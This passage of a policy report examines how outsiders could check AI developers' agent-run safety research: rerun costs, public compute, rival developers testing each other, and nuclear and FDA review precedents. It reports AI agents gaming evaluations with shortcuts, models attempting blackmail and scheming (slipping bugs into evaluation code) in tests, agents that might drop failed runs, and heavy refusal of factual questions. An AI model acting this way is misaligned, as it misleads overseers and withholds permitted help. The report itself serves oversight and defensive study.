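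A rerun also repeats the original mistakes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. When checking answers to maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it chose that answer and ignored the weak model. Anyone who reran that code would have got the same good score. Shortcuts like this even worked on separate test sets of different or harder problems, which were meant to catch them. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified the cheating, but concluded that such methods need testing on entirely new datasets.

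If the developer's model is private, an outsider can repeat the study on an open-weight one. This requires a description detailed enough to rebuild the experiment, but no confidential information. Getting the same result suggests that the effect isn't specific to one model, though it doesn't prove that the private model has it too.

A new experiment is the only one of the four that can show that the original test measured the wrong thing or measured it too crudely. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities, but they checked each method on only 200 to 300 questions per ability, so a method could pass unless the score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out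 a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Rerunning the same check would probably give the same result. A reviewer who used four times as many questions would halve the margin of error and could probably tell whether a ten-point drop was real.

A failed new experiment is harder to interpret than a failed rerun. If the same code on the same model gives a much lower score, something is wrong with the original result, whereas the developer can blame a lower score from a different test on the test itself.

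Even for an exact rerun, the reviewer and the developer should agree beforehand on how large a gap between scores counts as a failure to replicate. The benchmarks in the August study averaged about 200 examples each. If a model's true score is 70%, two measurements on different sets of 200 examples can differ by nine points by chance.

### What it would cost

Chen and colleagues gave each method about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200, a high-end GPU, and roughly 30 minutes of evaluation. At one GPU-hour each, the 1,601 attempts come to about 1,600 GPU-hours. Each agent also cost roughly $4 an hour in Claude usage fees. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, which comes to at most 2,400 agent-hours, or about $9,600.

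The table assumes that a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

| What the reviewer does | What she needs from the developer | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses the scores | Logs of every attempt | None | Close to zero |
| Reruns the ten winning methods, five times each | Code for those methods | 50 | $150 |
| Reruns every attempt | Code for every attempt | 1,600 | $4,800 |
| Repeats the whole search with new agents | The software that runs the agents | 1,600 | $14,400 |

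In the last two rows, rerunning every attempt checks the reported scores, while repeating the search checks whether agents can reliably find good methods. The second check is different because new agents will try different things.

These figures leave out the automated audits and the work on larger models, so the true cost would be higher. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on model fees and computing for 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour. At that rate, 2,400 agent-hours would cost about $53,000. Ordinary alignment papers can be much cheaper. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, a November paper on a training method, reports using 153 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU for all of its experiments, which would cost under $500 at the same price per GPU-hour.

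For experiments of this size, the reviewer's time costs more than the computing. At the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, three days of a reviewer's work would cost $3,600, which is 24 times the GPU bill for rerunning the ten winning methods.

Larger experiments are harder to rerun. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The paper doesn't report the computing power involved, but if the study used 500 GPUs throughout, repeating it would take 30,000 GPU-hours and cost $90,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a safety institute. The main obstacle is that nobody outside Anthropic has the early version of the model.

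Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. This would make both the research and its replication more expensive. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a developer's full training run, so a claim that depends on one may be impossible to replicate independently, such as the claim that certain training data made a model more honest.

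### Public computing power

In the United States, researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), for time on government-funded supercomputers and for cloud computing and AI models from private companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators since 2024. In September, a new operations centre received $35 million over five years to run it.

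*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the hardware as of January. The government-funded systems include 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation, which came just before the H200, and many older GPUs. NAIRR may not get all the time on these machines. NSF also announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would contribute a million H100 hours, enough to run 114 GPUs for a year.

Developers have far more computing power than NAIRR provides. CSET estimated in 2024 that NAIRR's initial capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, while Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000. Almost 90% of NAIRR's initial capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October. The 1,360 newer GPUs amount to less than 1% of what either company had bought by 2024, and developers' clusters have grown since.

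Britain and the European Union have larger public machines. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which combine an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same chips. Researchers must apply for time on both, and safety projects compete with other uses.

But a reviewer doesn't need to match a developer's cluster to check one study. If all 1,360 American GPUs were free, they could finish the 1,600 GPU-hours in the example in just over an hour. A machine with eight GPUs would take just over eight days.

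NAIRR's rules are a bigger obstacle than its size. Applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the US, use their time within 12 months and make their results public. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, and applicants can wait three months for a decision and another one to three weeks for access. NAIRR reviews applications for smaller start-up awards within two weeks, but these awards last up to three months and cover only one system.

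Start-up awards suit replication of published work. A university team could apply for one, rerun the winning methods from the August study and publish what it found. The awards don't suit confidential reviews, because the results have to be public. They also don't suit reviews just before a release, when evaluators may have less than a week with a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to NAIRR, and every contributor has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. A researcher who wants to check Anthropic's work might not want Anthropic to see her proposal. NAIRR sensibly lets applicants who request only government-funded machines ask to be hidden from the private partners.

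### Do results on open models carry over?

Replication by outsiders is much more useful if results on open-weight models also hold for models that developers haven't released. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested their winning methods on somewhat larger models, and also had 12 agents work for a week on each of two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. On both, the agents reduced all ten failures together. These two models are many times larger than the ones in the main experiments, but probably still much smaller than frontier models.

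Wen and colleagues got better results from the agents' methods on small open models than on a commercial one. They measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents' best method closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods. It also closed 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

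They suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's judgements was too simple. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says they tried the agents' most effective method. The technical post identifies it as a method that closed 78% of the gap, so the one that closed 97% may never have been tested on a commercial model. A reader who relied on the summary would think the agents' best idea had failed, but the evidence shows only that a weaker one did.

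A method can also fail on small models and work on large ones. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on their small models, but thought they might work on more capable ones. If an outsider can't replicate a developer's result on an open model, the developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that the model was too weak.

A shorter lag between open and closed models would make that excuse less convincing. It wouldn't remove the problem, because two equally capable models can behave quite differently if their developers trained them differently. A model that recognises tests might also behave well in an experiment for reasons that don't apply to one that doesn't recognise them. When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, they added a rule rejecting any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

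How useful open models are for checking a study depends on its claim. If a study claims that a statistical method detects lies from a model's internal activity, an outsider can learn a lot by trying the method on several open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, could help with this because it is meant to let US researchers study the internal computations of large models. If the claim is that one particular unreleased model doesn't lie, tests on open models can't settle it. But if the study's method failed on every open model an outsider tried, that would be a good reason to ask the developer for more evidence.

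### Getting the computing power from developers

Developers could lend reviewers computing power, but free credits create a conflict of interest. Donating to a shared pool would weaken that conflict because the developer would not choose who receives the computing time. Voltage Park donated its million hours this way, through NAIRR. A pool would still not give reviewers access to unreleased models.

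Reviewers would probably have to run these experiments inside the developer's offices. The experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 is a good candidate, because it had no independent test. Instead of repeating the 60 hours of training, a reviewer could test the final model in situations that neither the agent nor Anthropic had seen, which needs only enough computing power to run the model. She would learn much more from this than from an exact rerun, which would score the model with the same automated audit whose score the agent was trying to improve.

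The developer would control the machines, so the reviewer would need a way to check that she had the right model. For example, the developer could publish, along with the result, a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewer could then compute the code herself and compare the two.

A law could also require developers to reserve a small share of their computing power for outside replication. If a developer had 100,000 GPUs, reserving 0.1% of them would provide 876,000 GPU-hours a year, enough to rerun every attempt in the August study more than 500 times. A small team of reviewers would run out of time long before using all of those GPU-hours.

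For studies like that one, a right to a rerun would be more useful than a reserved share of computing power. The reviewer would name a study, and the developer would have to provide the model, the code and enough computing power by a deadline. A reserved share would matter more if developers began to rely on experiments that train large models for weeks. One replication might then use most of a year's share, and without one the developer could refuse by saying it needed the GPUs for its next model.

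## Can rival developers check each other's safety research?

A rival developer could run experiments that few other outsiders can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have large computing clusters, models of similar size, and staff whose job is to run alignment experiments. So far, though, they have mainly tested each other's released models, which is a much smaller job than reviewing research.

### The 2025 exchange

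In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Each company used the other's API, the service programmers use to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic's half of the exercise, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A Claude agent played the user in long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, almost always with no indication of which model was being tested. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist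 attack, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had modified the scenario for those two models, so the figures aren't comparable with other models' results.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. Both models did about as well as o3, or slightly better, at following a business's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, which made them less useful but reduced the number of false statements.

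To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times through each of 13 scenarios. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, but overall Anthropic's and OpenAI's models barely differed. In one scenario, a model had to clean up an evaluation's code, knowing that its research funding depended on the success rate staying low. OpenAI checked whether the model would slip in bugs to lower the rate. A reviewer of AI-generated safety research would worry about similar behavior.

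Each company reported a flaw in its own tests that put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave the models tools through a text format built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use mistakes that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI scored the jailbreak tests with an automatic grader that often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that such errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

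OpenAI said the exercise had largely confirmed its research priorities. It also valued some unusual scenarios, such as Anthropic's tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders, and it wanted more standardised testing software. Anthropic said it had learned about its models' limitations and improved its tools. But it expected such exchanges to stay a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and work best with people who know the other company's models well. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use would scale better.

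### Testing a rival's model is not reviewing its research

Suppose Anthropic claims that a new training method has made Claude less deceptive. OpenAI could test Claude and find that it rarely deceives anyone. The result wouldn't show that the method was the cause, that Anthropic's agents ran the experiment they described, or that they reported all their attempts instead of only the best one.

To review a rival's research, OpenAI would need the code, the prompts, the failed runs, the saved versions of the model and access to the people who chose the question. OpenAI now shows some of this kind of material to its four outside assessors, according to ITPro, but none of them is a rival developer.

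The 2026 plans for rivals to check each other were also about testing models. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed another exchange. AzerNEWS's summary, *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, says each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

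Accounts differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as continuing, while AzerNEWS says it's unclear whether the companies finalised the deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a claim from a podcast that they abandoned it at the contract stage for unknown reasons. This last source is the weakest of the three, but the companies don't seem to have published results from a second exchange.

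Elon Musk made a broader proposal the same month. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. He said his rivals hadn't agreed.

### Why a rival might be a good reviewer

The 2025 exchange is some evidence that rivals have the skill to check each other's work. When testing a competitor's model, OpenAI's staff could tell real jailbreaks from grader mistakes, which takes practice that most auditors don't have.

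Rivals also have the computing power to repeat each other's experiments. In the earlier example, repeating Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 would take 30,000 GPU-hours. A developer with 100,000 GPUs could supply that in 18 minutes, if it could use them all at once.

Musk said companies would at least have competitors marking their homework, which would make it far more likely that somebody found problems. But a rival's desire to embarrass a competitor may matter less than its interest in whether a method works. If Anthropic publishes a way to make models more honest, OpenAI might want to use it, and would lose time and money if the result were wrong.

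This suggests a kind of review that rivals could start without an access agreement. OpenAI could take the public code from the study by Chen and colleagues and try the winning methods on one of its own large models. University teams can only try them on open models, and an Anthropic method that had worked on small models barely helped Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's test would show whether the methods work beyond small models. It would have to publish the result, even a negative one, but neither company would have to reveal how it trains its models.

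A competitor is commercially independent but, like other reviewers from the field, may share many of the developer's assumptions. In 2025, for example, both companies relied on AI systems to score many of the tests.

### What could go wrong

**Trade secrets.** In August 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the companies reached a new agreement in December, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. If OpenAI was this worried about a product it sells, it would be far more worried about a rival reading its research logs, because a list of failed runs would show the rival which ideas aren't worth trying.

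A model's answers are also sensitive because, as Ehsan points out, a tester could use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A promise not to keep data might prevent this, but reviewers would still remember what they learned from a rival's experiments. A company could send reviewers who would stay away from competing work for a year, though few companies would want to spare their best alignment researchers for that long.

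Antitrust laws restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If a rival told Anthropic that benchmark answers had leaked into Anthropic's training data, that would be hard to describe as such an agreement. The legal risk would be greater if the two companies agreed that neither would release a model until the other had approved the research behind it, because each could then delay the other's product.

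Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. The exemption would help a company warn its rivals about a dangerous behaviour it had found, but it's unclear whether it would cover a full review of the rivals' research.

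If Anthropic criticises OpenAI's research harshly this year, it can expect the same treatment next year, so both companies might prefer to be gentle. Their 2025 reports on each other were fairly gentle, and Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. That may have been true, but with only two reviewers, each also under review, readers can't tell whether leniency influenced the reports.

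Business ties between rivals add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* reports that Google Cloud has begun offering OpenAI's models to selected customers. Google would therefore have a commercial reason to overlook serious faults in them. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone safer.

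The fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit also applies to reviews by rival developers. Musk said a developer that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability.

A rival developer might exaggerate small problems. If OpenAI had published its jailbreak scores for Claude without reading the transcripts closely, the scores would have accurately recorded the grader's output but made Claude look clearly weaker than it was. OpenAI did check the transcripts, and OpenAI and Anthropic also saw each other's results before publication, which probably helped. If the research were confidential, nobody else could check a rival's accusation, so an evaluator such as METR would need to have the same evidence and settle disputes.

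The 2025 exchange showed little sign of exaggeration, but each company knew that the other was about to publish too, a restraint that would be missing from a one-sided review.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear power companies have inspected each other's plants for more than four decades. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set its own safety standards and evaluate whether plants met them. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

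Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, read records, interview people, and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. The plant then gets a confidential report and a rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

The confidentiality is meant to make staff more candid, but it also removes public pressure, so INPO relies on pressure from peers and insurers. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the chief executives learned one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and charges higher premiums for bad ratings.

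The record since then is encouraging. In 1980, American reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2000, they produced nearly 90%. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year to fewer than one, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It's hard to know how much of this INPO caused. The federal regulator became stricter over the same period, training improved, and competition in electricity markets gave companies a reason to keep their plants running. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison.

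Two cases show the limits of peer review. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer review had identified the problem, but it took a regulator with legal power to force a change. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid ate into the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator noticed before workers found a large cavity in 2002.

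### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

| What helped INPO | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part | Yes, all US operators joined | No, Meta opposes industry-wide coordination |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Partly |
| Members have little reason to hide methods from each other | Mostly, since they served different regions | No, they compete for the same customers |
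| A bad review costs money | Yes, through insurance | No comparable scheme |
| A regulator can act if peers fail | Yes | Only in some places |
| Reviewers agree on good practice | Yes, after years of work | Rarely, for alignment research |

AI developers share some risk. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, AI-related shares fell around the world, including a 10% drop in SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, according to La Tercera. But when California sued over incidents in which AI agents got out of control, it sued only OpenAI. A competitor might even gain customers from such a lawsuit. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators had more reason than AI developers do now to fear that another accident anywhere would close their own plants.

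The lack of competition among nuclear utilities is probably the hardest condition for AI developers to reproduce. One utility could teach another to run its reactor better without losing customers, but if Google showed OpenAI a faster way to check its agents' research, OpenAI might release its next model sooner.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on testing, supports outside research, and gives members a way to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, much as INPO circulates lessons from accidents. But unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't send teams to inspect its members or rate them, and that is the part of INPO's work that would matter most for checking research.

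Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-part plan that included embedded evaluators and coordination between developers. Within two weeks, a plan for a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, had become public. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

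Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch an authority that would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies were still considering whether the authority should assess models itself. They had approached two former White House officials about leading it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

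*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The comparison leaves this out. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing. Without that backing, a body would depend on companies' willingness to stay.

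If the authority did send inspectors, it could follow the example of INPO, whose teams mostly judge how people run a plant and don't redo the engineering behind the reactor. A team drawn from several developers could similarly examine how a company supervises its agents' research: whether it logs every run, whether the agents can edit those logs, how often staff overrule an AI reviewer, and what happens to a result that would delay a launch. Inspectors would see fewer secrets than in a full review of the experiments. They could also bring useful ideas back to their own companies, which gives those companies a reason to lend good people.

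Such a team would be best at detecting when a company keeps no record of its failed runs. An insurer would have to agree to take part before the authority could offer lower premiums to members that pass.

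## How do regulators check safety evidence that companies produce in drugs, nuclear power and banking?

Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, reactor designers calculate how their own reactors would behave in an accident, and large banks estimate how much their own trades could lose. Government regulators then have to decide whether to believe the results. Outside reviewers of an AI developer's safety research are in a similar position, and these regulators have decades of experience checking such evidence. Most of the examples below are American.

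### Drugs: redoing the company's analysis

A company must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The company files a protocol describing what the trial will measure and normally fixes its statistical analysis plan before anyone sees the results. The FDA therefore knows which trials exist and what each was supposed to show, so the company can't easily report only the favorable ones.

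When the company applies to sell the drug, it sends the data for each patient in the main trials, along with its own report and the code behind it. FDA statisticians rerun the main analysis and then try other reasonable ones. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients the drug and 100 a placebo. Twenty people on the drug drop out because of side effects, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve, compared with 50 of the 100 on placebo. If the company leaves out the dropouts, 60% improve on the drug and 50% on placebo. If the FDA counts them as failures, the drug's rate falls to 48%, below the placebo's. Neither analysis involves fraud, but a reader who had only the company's report might never see the second result.

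FDA inspectors also visit a small share of the hospitals and compare patients' records with the submitted data. In 2007, the health department's inspector general estimated that the agency had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

After a 60-day initial screening, the FDA aims to decide on most applications for new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. In fiscal 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to file an application that included clinical data. Such fees, which Congress introduced in 1992, now cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The company pays when it applies, so it can't reward a favourable decision, and it doesn't choose the reviewers. The fee is therefore much less of a problem than Anthropic's direct payments to Faculty.

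The industry got review deadlines in return for the fees, though, and these may weaken safety checks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, deadlines sometimes lead reviewers to approve drugs they would have questioned with more time.

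### What the FDA missed about Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 people, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The published article included 17 of the 20 heart attacks, because the other three happened after a cut-off date. The FDA had data on all 20 and discussed them in public in February 2001.

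The warning on Vioxx's label didn't change until April 2002, after long negotiations between the FDA and Merck. At the time, the FDA had little power to order a new label or a new trial once a drug was on sale. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further studies.

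The FDA had the data on Vioxx and heart attacks but lacked the power to act quickly. In 2008, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had consulted for people suing Merck, published a study in *JAMA* of documents from the lawsuits. They reported that in April 2001, Merck counted 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo in an internal analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In the analysis it sent the FDA that July, Merck counted 29 and 17, mainly because it left out people who died some time after they stopped taking the drug.

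Both counts came from the same trials, but the choice of whom to count reduced a nearly threefold difference to a much smaller one. An agent that drops failed runs makes a similar choice, and a reviewer needs the complete records to detect it.

### When AI produces the evidence for a drug

The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Most of the uses the agency describes, such as predicting how a drug will behave in the body or sorting reports of side effects, are narrower than an AI agent doing research.

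The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to judge evidence that companies produce with AI. The company defines the question the AI will help answer and its exact role, then assesses the risk. It plans how to show that the AI's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the AI is good enough for that role. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with it before they start.

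Risk here depends on how much a decision relies on the AI's output and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one hypothetical example from the FDA, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because a mistake could kill someone and nothing else would catch it. In another example, an AI system checks the volume of drug in every vial. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the factory independently measures a sample of each batch, so the risk is only medium. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for every category of information on its list, including the model's architecture and training data.

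This approach suits AI-generated safety research quite well. If a developer releases a model because one agent-run study found it honest, the decision depends entirely on that study and the risk is high. If a safety institute has independently tested the same model, an error in the study matters less. A reviewer could use the two questions to decide which of 3,200 results to look at first.

The details of the FDA's draft guidance are less suited to AI agents that do research. The FDA asks how a company trained its model and whether the data suited the task, which makes sense for a model that predicts one side effect. But an agent may design an experiment, write the code and interpret the outcome, and its general training data reveals little about whether it did this work honestly. The draft also excludes AI used for tasks such as drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient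 safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. An agent that chose which patients to leave out of an analysis would clearly affect reliability, but a company might describe it as a writing assistant and treat it as excluded.

The guidance is not binding. The FDA's drug centre still called it a draft in mid-2026, and the agency doesn't seem to have finalised it since. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, agreed ten broader principles (EMA, 2026, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*). They include documenting data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can verify them, and testing the complete system, including the people who work with the AI. The principles set no thresholds. By July, the drug centre was also planning guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations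 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

A proposal from the FDA's device centre comes closer to judging an agent. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Because nobody can test every input, the centre is considering an assessment modelled on how hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. It would test the system's knowledge, safety behaviour and, for agents, ability to carry out multi-step tasks, then confirm the results in realistic conditions. A safety institute could likewise test a developer's research agent on studies with known flaws and known answers before trusting its work.

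Passing one such test wouldn't justify trusting the agent everywhere. When the FDA accepts a new alternative to animal testing for one drug, it doesn't approve the method in general, as The National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains. The method may still be inadequate for other questions or products.

FDA staff also use AI, including an agency-wide language model called Elsa for jobs such as summarising reports. In December 2025 the agency announced plans for AI agents to support reviews and inspections. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who championed this use of AI, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left. The National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) says staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews,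 inspections and investigations. The title uses "super intelligence" because agencies now write that instead of "artificial intelligence" under a September executive order.

### Nuclear power: approving the method before the result

The safety evidence for a nuclear reactor is mostly calculation, because a regulator can't ask a company to deliberately cause a meltdown. The designer uses computer programs called codes to simulate accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the fuel would stay within legal limits. In the US, for example, the metal cladding around the fuel in a conventional reactor must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a cooling pipe breaks.

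The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually reviews a method of safety analysis separately from the plant. A company describes its computer code, the equations in it, and how well it reproduces experiments in test facilities. The NRC may then approve the method with conditions, such as a range of pressures or a type of fuel, and other applications can rely on it as long as they meet those conditions. This saves time, and it means that NRC staff debate how to measure safety before they see the results a company wants them to accept.

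The NRC also has its own computer codes, including TRACE, which simulates how water and steam carry heat through a reactor. Staff build their own model of the plant and simulate selected accidents to see whether their results roughly match the company's. They concentrate on the cases with the smallest safety margins or the most uncertain physics rather than repeating every calculation.

Even these checks aren't fully independent. TRACE and some companies' codes are based on the same older codes, which US government laboratories wrote. If a shared equation is wrong, both codes could give the same wrong answer, much as two AI models can. Nuclear engineers can at least compare both codes with experiments that measure the temperature of heated metal.

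A calculation also covers only the accidents that somebody thought of. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. In March 2020, about three years into the review, the independent experts who advise the NRC warned that the nuclear reaction might restart after some accidents. Steam would condense into water without boron, the element that helps keep the reaction shut down, and that water could later reach the core. NuScale changed the design. Rerunning the original calculations more carefully would not have found the problem, because they did not cover this possibility.

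This process is slow and expensive. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports that licensing NuScale's design took seven years and cost $500 million. The NRC charges applicants more than $300 an hour and has to recover almost all its budget from fees. By its own figures, it billed companies $213.4 million for licensing, inspections and similar services in fiscal 2025. An executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

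In April 2026, the NRC also proposed a faster route for designs that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that oppose nuclear power, object that the executive orders behind the proposal don't excuse the NRC from its legal duties or from due process. The proposal also raises the question of how far a reviewer can rely on someone else's tests, which in this case would have been run by a department that wants more reactors.

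### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each operating nuclear power site. They walk through the plant, watch operators and maintenance crews, and read the plant's internal reports of problems. Federal rules require the owner to give them office space and immediate access, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to. The government pays the inspectors and moves them after some years so that they don't become too close to the people they oversee.

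Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for embedded assessments of AI developers, but the assessors have had much less power. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the outside team couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

Resident inspectors can still miss things, as they did at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor lid. Rust kept clogging filters in the building, and the inspectors knew about the filters but didn't connect them to the lid. In autumn 2001, concern about cracks at similar plants led NRC headquarters to draft an order that would have shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection. The company argued for a delay, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had driven much of this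 decision. The company later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information.

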